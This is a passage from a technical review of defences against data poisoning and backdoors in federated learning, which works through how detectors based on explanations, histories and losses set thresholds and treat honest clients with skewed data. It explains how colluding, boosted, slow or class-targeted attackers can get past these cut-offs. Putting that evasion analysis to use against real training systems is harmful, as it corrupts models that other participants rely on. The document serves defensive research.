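The harm from mistaking an honest client for an attacker also depends partly on the server's policy. A server can leave a client's update out of the average and still send that client the global model. The client then keeps most of the benefit, although the model never learns from the client's unusual examples.

Keeping skewed-data clients had almost no benefit for the global model in the experiments. Under label flipping, the two filters' global models differed by at most 0.07 percentage points on each dataset. The test images were ordinary, so an improvement on rare cases might not have shown up. Testing the global model on the kinds of examples that only skewed-data clients hold would show whether keeping those clients helps with such cases.

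### Backdoors and boosted updates

Plain averaging let the backdoor succeed on 99% to 100% of images with the trigger. DDaBA reduced this to between 27% and 31%, and RAB²-DEF to about 1%, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 96.1%. Taking the median of the parameters also cut the backdoor's success on the digits to 1.6%, but accuracy fell to 92.4%. A defence that reverses some parameter changes when clients disagree about their direction cut the backdoor's success on the digits to 0.9%, slightly better than RAB²-DEF, but again with lower accuracy.

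A backdoored model should behave normally on ordinary images, so it's surprising that explanations on those images revealed the backdoor so well, and that DDaBA, which measures only accuracy on them, removed 3.83 of the five attackers on the digits. The likely reason is boosting, the multiplication used in model replacement. The attackers in the DDaBA experiments divided the boost among themselves, so with five attackers among 30 equally weighted clients, each would have multiplied its change by six. The later experiments probably used the same boosting, because their results for label flipping under plain averaging are nearly identical to the earlier ones.

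Boosting makes an attacker much easier to tell from an honest client. Suppose the two-feature model is fully trained, and the earlier label flipper's training shrinks each weight from the honest value βᵢ to 0.6βᵢ. Cosine similarity ignores size, so its attributions have a similarity of 1 with an honest client's, and RAB²-DEF would not detect it. If the flipper multiplies its change by six, it moves each weight by −2.4βᵢ instead of −0.4βᵢ and submits −1.4βᵢ. Every attribution then has the wrong sign, and the similarity is −1.

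Checking the size of updates might also have caught the boosted attackers, without any explanations. The harder comparison, between clients with skewed data and attackers that send their poisoned models unboosted, is missing. A single unboosted attacker does less damage, but several can still do harm over many rounds.

Attacks on only a few classes are another gap. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues flipped labels at random, which disturbs a model's explanations on every digit. An attacker that swaps 1 and 7 disturbs only two digits in ten. Suppose two clients' explanations have a similarity of 0.9 on digits they agree about and 0.2 on the rest. The attacker's average similarity to an ordinary client is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. An honest client that has forgotten five digits averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so ranking by average similarity would make it look more suspicious than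 the attacker. Real clients start each round from the global model and may forget less than this, but the ranking could still be wrong. A separate score for each class would at least show the server on which classes each client differs.

### Honest clients with a different solution

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assume that clients' updates converge to a common solution. That is reasonable for handwriting, where a 0 is a ring whoever writes it, but less so for hospitals with different equipment. One scanner may show a disease most clearly as a change in outline, and another as a change in texture. Models trained at the two hospitals can both classify their own patients' images correctly while relying on different parts of the image.

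In the example with five clients, E could be such a hospital. Suppose its scanner displays the useful sign in the third region, and its model has learned to rely on that region without any poisoning. E's attribution vector is still (1, 0, 5), and the server still removes E. E would be at a further disadvantage if all the reference images came from the type of scanner the other hospitals use.

If D instead uses the same scanner as E and has the same attributions, the similarity between them is 1, which raises both their scores to 0.353. The highest score is 0.566, so each has a gap of 0.213. The average gap is 0.089 and the cut-off is 0.271, so the server keeps both. An honest hospital's inclusion in the average therefore depends on whether another hospital with the same equipment takes part in that round.

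Two attackers that submit (1, 0, 5) get through for the same reason. Together they receive two sevenths (29%) of the weight, compared with 40% under plain averaging. Three such attackers would set the standard themselves. If A and B were the only other clients, the attackers would have the highest scores, count as top clients, and receive 75% of the weight, compared with 60% under plain averaging.

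Attackers don't need a majority to escape this cut-off. If a third of the clients share one large gap and the others have none, the average gap is a third of the attackers' gap. The cut-off is slightly more than three times that average, so it is just above the attackers' gap. This problem affected DDaBA when ten of 30 clients were malicious. Its accuracy on the digits under label flipping fell to 42.4%, while a variant that removed every client whose gap exceeded a fixed fraction of the largest gap had 96.5% accuracy. RAB²-DEF uses DDaBA's original cut-off, and its published tests use far fewer attackers.

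A server could compare each client only with its closest neighbours rather than with all clients. Two hospitals with the same rare scanner would then make each other look normal, but so would two colluding attackers. In a talk, Dmitrienko (2023) raised the same difficulty for clustering in general. When there are several backdoors and the honest clients' data also differ, a small separate cluster may be either benign or malicious. To decide, the server needs outside information, such as a record of which hospital uses which scanner, along with reference images from each scanner type.

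Some clients are neither honest nor attackers in the usual sense. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes "selfish" clients, which alter their training to pull the global model towards their own data. Their training examples may be genuine. If such a client submits a model that relies on features appropriate to its data, its attributions can look like those of an honest client with the same data, even though it is cheating the other clients.

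### Learning the honest range without explanations

Other recent detectors use only the updates to estimate how much honest clients vary. In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) assume there are no attackers in the first 5 to 15 rounds. During these rounds, the server measures the cosine similarity of the models' last-layer gradients and splits the clients into two groups. It treats the larger, denser group as normal and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarities. In later rounds, it removes any client whose similarity is too many standard deviations from that mean.

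GShield defended well against label flipping in tests with 50 clients and moderately skewed data. On one network traffic dataset, with a quarter of the clients malicious and a five-round clean period, the global model still recognised 76.8% of the attacked class, compared with less than 1% under each of four other defences.

The clean period is a problem for clients with skewed data, though. The grouping method always produces two groups, so the server leaves some clients out of the average in every clean round, even though all of them are assumed to be honest. It then learns the normal range from the remaining clients, so a client with unusual data may fall outside that range before any attack begins. Much like DDaBA's designers, Sameera and colleagues say their method, GShield, should remove "low-quality" models as well as malicious ones, but they don't report how many honest clients it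 removes.

*Sibai* (Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2025) includes clients with skewed data in its detector's training. The detector is a Siamese network, a pair of identical networks that learn whether two inputs are of the same kind. The inputs are compressed versions of clients' model parameters, along with their distances from the global model. According to the *Supplementary Material for Sibai* (2025), training used 520 simulated federations with 5,720 honest models and 4,145 poisoned ones. Many of the federations had data skewed towards one class, to varying degrees. Training took almost 24 hours, but checking 20 models takes about five seconds.

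In ten tests with mild skew, Sibai flagged no honest clients and missed one attacker. It can therefore separate at least some honest clients with skewed data from attackers without using explanations, on kinds of attack it has already seen. The set-up made this easier in one backdoor test, where the attackers mislabelled cars photographed in front of a striped background and the researchers removed all such cars from the honest clients' data. In practice, an honest client might have such images.

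*FedEDAuth* (2026), a system for recognising counterfeit computer chips, compares the internal representations that models produce. It ranked the five compromised clients in a federation of 50 as the five most suspicious. Its designers say that more varied data from honest clients could narrow the gap between them and the compromised ones.

No published experiment appears to test RAB²-DEF against GShield or Sibai on the same skewed-data clients, so it's unknown which method removes the fewest of them. Attributions do have practical advantages, since RAB²-DEF needs neither an attacker-free period nor a library of simulated attacks, and the operator can inspect the attributions. In an illustration by Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, the attributions for both ordinary and skewed-data clients' models highlight the outline of a 0, though more clearly for the ordinary client. The attributions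 for models poisoned by random labels or random weights highlight scattered pixels.

The picture is a single example, and the colluding or differently equipped clients described above would not produce such a clear contrast. But a hospital that learns its model was removed for relying on the lower-left corner of the image can check what its scanner puts there. It would not know what to check if it were told only how far its gradient was from the average.

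## Following attributions from round to round

A hospital with an unusual scanner produces an unusual model in every round. If a client's attributions match everyone else's for 50 rounds and then suddenly change, something has happened at that client. A server that keeps a record of earlier rounds can tell these cases apart. The record can also reveal damage that has already reached every client through the global model, which a comparison within one round would miss because all the clients share it.

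But the record also includes changes caused by ordinary learning. In the two-feature example, learning alone raised one feature's share of the attributions from 13% to 50%. A detector that uses history therefore needs a rule for which changes are normal.

### Sudden and gradual change

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish three speeds of concept drift. Suppose thieves stop using stolen cards abroad. The drift is sudden if they all stop on the day banks introduce a new check. It is incremental if the pattern passes through intermediate stages, for instance if thieves use the cards a little closer to home each month. It is gradual if the old and new patterns alternate for a while, with the old one becoming rarer. *Shift Happens* (2025), which deals with federated learning on streams of new data,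 groups the slow kinds together and notes that they are harder to detect because they consist of many small shifts.

Poisoning can be sudden or slow too. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that existing drift detectors treat every drift as coming from the source of the data, so they cannot distinguish real drift from drift faked by an attacker. Fake drift can make a model adapt to a false change or delay its adaptation to a real one. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware collected over time, lists retraining, shifts in the data, and adversarial influence as possible causes of changes in a detector's explanations.

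Holding the model fixed separates the first two causes, changes in the data and changes in the model. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) computes SHAP values for each month's payments twice, with a model trained only on the first three months and with a model retrained every month. With the fixed model, only the data can change the attributions. If a federated server explains each new model on the same reference inputs, only the model can change the attributions, though the model may have changed because a client's training data did.

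### Random forests that share the model's mistakes

In *Explaining predictions and attacks in federated learning via random forests*, Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) assign detection to the clients, each of which monitors the global model it receives.

1. In the first round, the client trains a random forest on 70% of its data. The experiments used 1,000 trees with at most five levels of decisions, so that a person could still read each tree.
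2. In every round, the client runs the new global model on the other 30% and collects the wrong predictions.
3. For each wrong prediction, it finds the trees that give the same wrong answer and records how important each feature is in those trees. A feature is important if splitting on it produces purer groups. The measure of impurity is the sum of f(1 − f) over the classes, where f is a class's share of the group. It is 0.5 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a group with only one.
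4. It averages these importances over all the matching trees and wrong predictions.
5. From the third round on, it divides the change since the previous round by the average change so far. A ratio above a threshold α raises an alarm. Haffar and colleagues recommend a value between 1.2 and 2, and used 1.5.

After an alarm, the client names any feature that accounts for more than a quarter of the total change.

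The forest never changes after the first round. Suppose it has two trees, and tree A gives "age" an importance of 0.8 while tree B gives it 0.1. In one round, A matches six of the model's wrong predictions and B matches four, so the average importance of "age" is (6 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.52. In the next round, A matches three and B matches seven, and the average falls to 0.31. Only the examples the model gets wrong have changed. A model could therefore rely on different features without raising an alarm, as long as it made the same mistakes. A backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions intact would have no effect on these importances.

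The method separates learning from attack by assuming that an average over many clients changes only a little in each round. This works well for a typical learning curve. If the importances change by 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 in successive rounds, every change after the first is smaller than the average of the changes before it, so the method raises no alarm. But the large early changes stay in the average and can hide a later attack. If an attack causes a change of 0.10 in the next round, five times the previous one, its ratio to the average is 0.10 / 0.075 = 1.33, still below the alarm threshold of 1.5. Using the average of only the two changes before the attack would give a ratio of 3.3.

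### Tests of the random-forest method

Haffar and colleagues trained models to predict income from census records and to predict whether a person is moving from place to place from body-sensor readings. They divided the data at random among 30, 50 or 100 clients and trained for ten rounds. Attacks began in round 4 and ended in round 7.

In the first tests, on the census data, a single client attacked by replacing 40% of its data with random values, scrambling three chosen features in 60% of its records, or flipping half of its 0 labels to 1. The method usually raised an alarm one round after the attack began, and sometimes two rounds after. In each test with scrambled features, it identified two of the three.

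Some alarms came in round 9 or 10, after the attack had stopped. By then the clients were training on correct data again, and the model was changing quickly as it recovered. Haffar and colleagues count these alarms as useful late detection. The alarms also show that rapid improvement can trigger the same alarm as an attack.

Further tests varied the number of attackers from one to just under half the clients. On the census data, the method detected more than 90% of attacks of every kind, except random-data attacks with 100 clients, of which it detected 75.5%. On the sensor data, it detected more than 90% of the feature and label attacks but few of the random-data attacks, which had hardly affected the model's accuracy. In all but one comparison, it beat a method that flags updates of unusual size. The comparison was uneven, though, because the other method had to identify an attacker, while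 the random forests only had to identify an attacked feature. The forests use the combined model, so they can't identify the client responsible.

With no attack, the false-positive rate was below 2% on the sensor data and below 18% on the census data. Haffar and colleagues explain the difference by the larger number of sensor features, which makes the change in each one smaller. The number of mistakes may also matter. With 100 clients, each had about 103 census records for checking the model, and a model with 82.3% accuracy gets about 18 wrong. On the sensor data, each client had about 4,080 records and the model got about 141 wrong. An average based on 18 mistakes changes a lot when the model corrects two or three of them.

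The method may also miss attacks that run from the first round to the last, since these may cause no noticeable change in any one round. Haffar and colleagues advise leaving such attacks to detectors on the server. They also left tests on heterogeneous data for later work. Clients can use the method to detect attacks by the server, too. In one test, the server began altering the global model in round 6 to extract a client's private data, and the client's forest raised an alarm one or two rounds later.

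### Tracing each client on two maps

*Federated Behavioural Planes* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) traces each client separately using *counterfactual explanations*, which give the smallest plausible change to an input that would alter the model's prediction. If a model classifies a night-time payment abroad as fraud, the counterfactual might be the same payment made by day. For a model that relies more on location, it might be a night-time payment in the customer's home country.

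Each client trains a counterfactual generator alongside its main model and sends both to the server. The server runs them on a small labelled validation set (89 examples for the smallest dataset, 250 for the others) and draws two maps.

To build the first map, the server records each model's error on every validation example and compresses that list of errors into two coordinates. Two clients with the same accuracy will be far apart on this map if they get different examples wrong.

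For the second map, the server uses each client's model to generate a counterfactual for every validation example. It then measures how far apart the clients' sets of counterfactuals are, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance points must move to turn one set into the other. For images, the counterfactuals change 1,000 features that another network has extracted, not the pixels.

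A client's positions in successive rounds form a path. In the published plots, honest clients with similar data move closer together. An attacker that adds random noise wanders around the global model, one that reverses the direction of training moves opposite to the global model, and one that flips labels moves away from the other clients. An operator could use these paths to guess the kind of attack, although Fenoglio and colleagues already knew which client was the attacker when they interpreted the plots.

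### From paths to weights

The aggregation rule, called Federated Behavioural Shields, turns the measurements into weights. A client's score for the round is

(1 − distance from zero error) / (average counterfactual distance to all clients)

The rule caps the error distance at 1 and divides each score by the sum of all the scores.

Suppose three honest clients each have an error distance of 0.2, and an attacker has one of 0.6. The honest clients' counterfactuals are 1 apart and each is 3 from the attacker's. An honest client's average distance, counting 0 for itself, is (0 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.25, and its score is 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64. The attacker's average distance is 2.25, and its score is 0.4 / 2.25 = 0.18. After rescaling, each honest client has 30.5% of the weight and the attacker has 8.5%, compared with 25% each under an equal average.

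The method uses a moving average of these weights over the last 30 rounds, so an honest client loses little from one odd round. The average also protects a client that has just turned malicious. If the attacker in the example behaved honestly for 29 rounds, its weight in the first round of the attack is (29 × 25% + 8.5%) / 30 = 24.5%. After ten rounds of attack, its weight is still 19.5%.

### What the maps add to accuracy

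Fenoglio and colleagues tested the rule for up to 200 rounds on clients with skewed data, of which about a fifth were malicious. The table gives the global model's accuracy, averaged over runs with no attack and runs with four kinds of attack, including label flipping. The older defences were the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median.

| Data | Best older defence | Errors only | Counterfactuals only | Both |
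|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 93.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Diabetes | 70.6% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 74.3% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Photos | 94.7% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

Counterfactuals did better than errors on all four datasets. Adding errors to the counterfactuals helped slightly on the two medical datasets, by less than the combined margin of error, and reduced accuracy on the two image datasets. A likely reason, given by Fenoglio and colleagues, is that errors also count against honest clients with skewed data, as they did in DDaBA.

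The moving average helped more on the tumour data than on the diabetes data. Without it, the rule reached 94.5% accuracy on the tumour data and 72.1% on the diabetes data. On the tumour data, comparing clients within each round therefore added 1.0 percentage point to the best older defence's accuracy, and the moving average added another 1.3. On the diabetes data, the comparison within rounds added 1.5 points and the moving average added 0.3. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest that the tumour clients' small datasets, with 77 training examples on average, may have made their training unstable, which averaging over rounds would smooth out.

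Fenoglio and colleagues tested the case of the unusual honest client by removing one client's kind of data from the validation set and adding an attacker that sent noise. Over 200 rounds, the unusual client's scores overlapped with those of the other honest clients and stayed clearly above the attacker's. This is encouraging, but a model with added noise is easy to tell from an honest one. A harder test would use an attacker with consistently swapped labels.

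The attacker that reversed the direction of training gained weight in the late rounds. By then the global model was hardly changing, so the reversed update was tiny, left the attacker's model almost identical to the previous global model, and did little harm.

The results measure accuracy, so they don't give the share of attackers caught or honest clients penalised. The main comparison also omits plain averaging under attack, which makes it hard to know how much damage the defences prevented. The attackers seem to have been malicious throughout, so the tests don't show how slowly the rule reacts when an honest client turns malicious.

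### Records of updates and losses

Other detectors track clients across rounds without using explanations. *FedRecover* (2022) describes a detector by Zhang and colleagues (not the *SoK* group) that predicts a client's next update from its earlier ones. The server flags the client if its updates differ from the predictions in several rounds.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* uses only the training loss that each client reports. It flags a client whose loss jumps or stays high without changing. A flagged client loses influence at once and regains it after a fixed number of rounds without another flag. This method reacts faster than a 30-round average, and an attacker that pauses for one round doesn't immediately recover its influence.

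In a test with five clients and 20 rounds, accuracy was 84% with this defence and 41% with plain averaging. According to the paper, the attacker altered the loss it reported. But plain averaging ignores reported losses, so something else must have lowered accuracy without the defence. The defence would miss an attacker that trained on poisoned data and reported a normal loss.

Any method of this kind needs a record of each client's past rounds. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which scores each client's update against a forecast from past rounds, has a separate procedure for "cold start" clients that have no recent record. Such clients may be common in large federations. If the server picks 10% of the clients at random each round, a client takes part in three of 30 rounds on average, and about 4% of clients never take part.

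### Attributing the loss to features

Jagtani and colleagues, whose simulations showed attributions shifting without an attack, also built a concept drift detector. It uses SAGE values, which apply Shapley's formula to a model's loss instead of its output, so a feature gets credit for making predictions more accurate.

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.60 when it is given neither of two features, 0.40 when it is given only the first, 0.50 when it is given only the second, and 0.20 when it is given both. The first feature reduces the loss by 0.20 if added first and by 0.30 if added second, so its SAGE value is the average, 0.25. The second feature's value is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. The two values add up to the full reduction of 0.40.

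SAGE needs correct labels, which SHAP doesn't. It can therefore register a change in the world before the model has adapted. Take a linear model with one feature, where β is the feature's true effect, w is the model's weight and v is the feature's variance. With squared error, the SAGE value is 2βwv. If the true effect reverses and the model stays the same, the SHAP values don't change, but the SAGE value turns from positive to negative. (The paper states that SAGE values are never negative, which this case contradicts.)

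In the federated version, all clients explain the same global model, each on its own test data, and the server takes a weighted average of their SAGE values. This average can hide a drift. In the simulation where the rule changed for only some clients, it stayed nearly flat because opposite shifts cancelled out.

### An alarm based on losses

The detector uses SAGE values only after an alarm, which depends on each client's loss under the global model. The server pools all the clients' losses from a window of recent rounds, measures the Wasserstein distance from that pool to the current round's losses, and divides the distance by the pool's standard deviation. The alarm threshold comes from a calibration period without drift.

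Two rules reduce false alarms. The score must exceed the threshold for several rounds in a row, and the count can start only in a round when the average loss has risen. The second rule prevents alarms while the model is improving. Once a count has started, the server stops updating the window so that the drift can't become part of the baseline.

The server discards the clients' identities when it pools the losses. Suppose four equal clients have losses of 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32 in every past round, with a standard deviation of 0.014. If all four losses rise by 0.02, the score is 0.02 / 0.014 = 1.4. If only the last client's loss rises, from 0.32 to 0.40, the average rise is 0.08 / 4 = 0.02, so the score is the same. The server therefore cannot distinguish a small change at every client from a large change at one client at this stage.

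Jagtani and colleagues report that the new detector averaged an F1 score of 0.97 and a delay of 1.9 rounds across six datasets, with five runs and four to ten clients for each dataset. The best standard method, which adds up small deviations in the overall loss until they cross a limit, averaged an F1 score of 0.78 and a delay of 3.0 rounds. The new detector had an F1 score of 1.00 on five datasets, including both with gradual drift. On the sixth, credit applications, it had an F1 score of 0.80 and a delay of 5.8 rounds.

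After an alarm, the clients compute SAGE values for the recent rounds and the server ranks the features. Jagtani and colleagues tried two ways of ranking, and comparing each feature's average attribution before and after the alarm worked better than applying the distribution score to its attributions. They scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means the right feature always came first and second place counts as 0.5. The simple comparison scored 0.81 with SAGE and 0.85 with ordinary SHAP values, against 0.66 and 0.67 for the distribution score. On the credit data, however, the simple comparison scored only 0.33 with SAGE.

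These results come from experiments on drift, with no attackers. However, in four of the six datasets the researchers created the drift by adding noise to one feature. In one of their poisoning attacks, Haffar and colleagues replaced the values of three features with random ones. The two operations have much the same effect on a client's data, so it's impossible to tell from this detector's alarm alone whether the cause was drift or sabotage.

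### Four changes over ten rounds

In this example, five equally weighted clients take part in ten rounds. In every round, the server uses the same reference inputs to measure the percentage of total attribution that each client's model gives to one feature. The example has four cases.

- All five clients gradually rely more on the feature because the model is learning.
- Client A starts poisoning its data in round 6.
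- Client A honestly receives a new kind of data in round 6, for instance from a new scanner.
- Client A poisons its data a little more in every round.

The table gives an invented series for each case. For simplicity, client A's change does not affect the other four clients.

| Round | Every client, shared learning | A, sudden attack | A, sudden new data | A, slow attack | Other clients in the last three cases |
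|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| 4 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| 5 | 28 | 24 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| 6 | 30 | 34 | 34 | 30 | 25 |
| 7 | 32 | 35 | 35 | 32 | 26 |
| 8 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 27 |
| 9 | 36 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| 10 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 29 |

The random-forest method's rule divides each change in the combined model by the average change so far. With shared learning, the combined figure rises by 2 points every round, so the ratio is always 1 and the rule raises no alarm. In the two sudden cases, the figure rises by 1 point a round until round 6, when it rises by (10 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 2.8 points. The ratio is then 2.8, which triggers the alarm. In the slow attack, the figure rises by 1.2 points every round, so the ratio is again 1 and the rule misses the attack.

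The rule behind the Behavioural Shields compares clients with one another, so it responds to the slow attack. Suppose the clients' counterfactuals are normally 3 units apart, each percentage point of difference in the table adds one unit to A's distance from the others, and all error scores are equal. By round 10, A is 9 points from the other clients in the last three cases, and its weight for that round falls from 20% to 9.9%. The moving average smooths out most of this drop. If the 20 rounds before the table were uneventful, A still has 18.3% of the weight after the sudden change and 17.7% after the slow attack, which started earlier. With shared learning, every client keeps 20%.

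Federated SAGE depends on the losses, which the table doesn't show. Shared learning lowers the average loss, so it can't trigger the alarm. New data at client A will raise A's loss if the global model performs poorly on them, and A will report the increase. An attacker can report a normal loss, and then the alarm depends on whether the poisoned model harms the other clients. An honest client with new data could therefore be more likely to trigger the alarm than an attacker.

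A slow enough attack can also escape the loss detector. If every loss rises by 0.001 per round and the window covers five rounds, the current losses stay 0.003 above the window's average, even after 100 rounds, when they have risen by 0.1 in total.

| Change | Random forests | Behavioural Shields | Federated SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared learning | No alarm | Equal weights | No alarm |
| Sudden attack by A | Alarm, with no client named | A loses weight | Alarm only if reported losses rise enough |
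| Sudden new data at A | Same alarm | A loses the same weight | Alarm if A's loss rises enough |
| Slow attack by A | No alarm | A loses weight slowly | No alarm if the attack is slow enough |

Client A's series is identical under shared learning and under the slow attack, so the server cannot tell them apart from A's history alone and must also compare A with the other clients. That comparison gets weaker if the poisoned updates also shift the global model, because the other clients then start each round closer to A. An honest client whose data change gradually, perhaps because its scanner is ageing, could also produce the same series as the slow attacker.

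The sudden attack and the sudden new data have identical series for every client, so no threshold or moving average applied to these numbers can separate them. Holding the model fixed doesn't help either. Client A could run the global model from round 5 on its old and new records and report how the attributions differ. If A reports honestly, the difference shows that its data changed in round 6, but falsified records would produce the same difference.

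## Setting the alarm threshold

Each detector reduces a client's attributions to a score, and the threshold determines which scores get a client flagged. No threshold can separate an attack from honest new data when both produce the same scores, but the server still needs one for all other cases. Several published detectors calculate the threshold from the current round's scores, including the attackers', which limits how many clients they can flag, however obvious the attack is.

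### ZTA-FL's cut-off at two standard deviations

Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, present ZTA-FL, which trains a network-intrusion detector across industrial devices. A security chip in each device proves the device's identity before every round. Intermediate servers, called fog nodes, compute SHAP values for each client's model on shared validation data and give it a stability score:

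s = 1 − ‖φ − φ_ref‖ / (‖φ_ref‖ + ε)

Here φ is the client's vector of feature importances, φ_ref is a reference vector, the double bars mean a vector's length, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the reference is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5, a client with (3, 4, 0) is 1.41 away from it and scores 0.72. A client with (1, 0, 5) is 6.56 away and scores −0.31.

The paper doesn't specify where the reference vector comes from. One passage describes comparing a client's current state with an earlier one. If that is the method, ordinary learning would lower honest clients' scores too, especially early in training.

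The fog node removes clients that score more than two standard deviations below the mean. It weights the others by the product of their score, their validation accuracy and the square root of their number of examples. Singh and colleagues tested this with 100 clients and ten fog nodes. When 30% of the clients flipped labels, the global model was 93.2% accurate, compared with 67.8% for plain averaging and 90.1% for the best other defence. Honest clients scored 0.89 on average and malicious clients 0.42, and the paper reports that the cut-off separates the two groups.

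A threshold two standard deviations below the mean can't flag every attacker when 30% of clients are attackers, if the mean and standard deviation cover all clients. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1 / (1 + k²) of any set of numbers can lie k or more standard deviations below their mean. For k = 2, the limit is 20%. The table shows what happens if every honest client scores 0.89 and every attacker scores 0.42.

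| Attackers | Mean | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Result for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Removed |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Exactly at the cut-off, so they pass |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.32 | Pass |

The attackers lower the mean and increase the standard deviation, and both changes lower the cut-off. If scores vary within each group, a few attackers may fall below 0.32, but the server still removes less than 20% in total.

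The limit is tighter in small groups. A fog node with ten clients can remove at most one, because two would be 20%. If 30 attackers are spread at random over ten such nodes, about one node in nine has exactly one attacker, so the filter removes about one of the 30.

The problem disappears if the mean and standard deviation come from honest clients alone. The cut-off then stays above 0.42 as long as those clients' scores have a standard deviation below 0.235. However, the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

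The weights may explain much of the 93.2% accuracy. If all clients have equal data and validation accuracy, attackers who make up 30% of the clients but score 0.42 get only 17% of the total weight. Lower validation accuracy would reduce their share further. Singh and colleagues found that SHAP-based aggregation raised accuracy under attack from 67.8% to 91.4%, but they didn't test the filter and the weights separately.

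### The detection theorem

Singh and colleagues support the filter with a theorem. It assumes that an attacker who changes the global model's parameters by α moves the SHAP values by at least ρα, where ρ is the smallest sensitivity of SHAP values to any attack. According to the theorem, the server removes the attacker with a probability above 75% if α exceeds 2σ / (ρL), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest scores. The paper doesn't define L.

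The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that every attack moves the SHAP values. Suppose an attacker uses one internal unit of the network to recognise a backdoor trigger. If the unit outputs zero for every input the explainer runs, it has no effect on the attributions. Then ρ is zero, no finite attack is large enough to meet the condition, and the theorem gives no protection.

The condition is also too weak for the attacks it does cover. On the most natural reading, L converts distances into scores, so the condition guarantees only that the attacker scores below 1 − 2σ. But the cut-off is two standard deviations below the honest mean. If the honest mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the cut-off is 0.83, while the condition only requires a score below 0.94. An attacker that scores 0.93 therefore meets the theorem's condition and still scores higher than the average honest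 client.

The 75% figure comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least three quarters of any set of values lie within two standard deviations of their mean. The proof applies this to honest clients, so it shows that the server keeps at least 75% of them, not that it catches 75% of attackers. Cantelli's inequality raises the guarantee to 80%, because only low scores lead to removal.

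Under this guarantee, the server could still remove up to a fifth of all honest clients in every round. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, the figure is 2.3%. Singh and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 8.2% when each client held only one class. With ten honest clients per fog node, the rule can't flag more than 10% of them, so 8.2% is close to the maximum.

### RAB²-DEF's cut-off at three times the mean

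RAB²-DEF ranks clients by how similar their explanations are and measures each client's gap from the top score. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assume, without testing, that the gaps follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. They apply Tukey's rule for outliers, which sets the cut-off at the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the upper and lower quartiles.

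For an exponential distribution with mean m, the quartiles are m ln(4/3) and m ln 4, and the distance between them is m ln 3. The cut-off is therefore

m (ln 4 + 1.5 ln 3) ≈ 3.03m

The probability that an exponential variable exceeds 3.03 times its mean is e^(−3.03), or 4.8%. If the assumption holds and all 30 clients in a round are honest, the server still removes 1.4 of them on average.

The removal rate depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the similarity scores of 30 honest clients follow a normal distribution. The best score is then typically about two standard deviations above the average, so the average gap to the best score is also about two standard deviations. This puts the cut-off about six standard deviations below the best score, or four below the average, and the server removes almost nobody.

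Whatever the distribution, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1/3.03 of the clients, just under a third, can have a gap of at least 3.03 times the mean. In a round with 30 clients, the server can therefore remove at most nine. When Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues introduced this cut-off in DDaBA in 2020, they acknowledged that attackers distort the distribution used to find them, but considered such a large share of attackers very unlikely.

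The presence of attackers can also keep the server from removing honest clients. Suppose a round has 20 ordinary clients with gaps of 0.01, five skewed-data clients with gaps of 0.10 and five attackers with gaps of 0.60. The mean gap is 0.123 and the cut-off is 0.374, so the server removes only the attackers. Without the attackers, the mean falls to 0.028 and the cut-off to 0.085, and the server removes all five skewed-data clients, although their gaps haven't changed. The published counts of skewed-data clients removed come from experiments with attackers, so they don't show what happens in attack-free rounds.

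### SHERPA's cut-off at the average

SHERPA clusters the clients' attributions, gives points for mixed clusters and removes clients whose score reaches the round's average. Whenever the scores differ, some client scores above average, so the rule removes at least one client even if none is poisoning.

Suppose all 20 clients are honest and two of them get one point each from stray vectors. The average is 0.1, and the server removes both. If 19 clients get one point and one gets none, the average is 0.95, and the server removes 19. If all the scores are equal, it removes either everyone or nobody, depending on whether it removes clients whose score equals the average.

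The size of the differences doesn't matter, so a client with one point in an otherwise clean round gets the same treatment as a client with ten. A fixed minimum score would prevent this, but the operator would then have to choose a threshold, which Sandeepa and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### How many flagged clients are malicious

A detector's error rates don't tell an operator how likely it is that a flagged client is malicious. That also depends on the share of attackers among all clients, the *base rate*. If p is this share, TPR the share of attackers caught and FPR the false-positive rate, the probability is

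p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

The table applies SHERPA's rates on the NSL-KDD network data (98% of attackers caught, 24.4% of honest clients flagged) to 1,000 clients. The first row has the same share of attackers as the experiment.

| Share of attackers | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Flagged clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 122 | 80% |
| 20% | 196 | 195 | 50% |
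| 10% | 98 | 220 | 31% |
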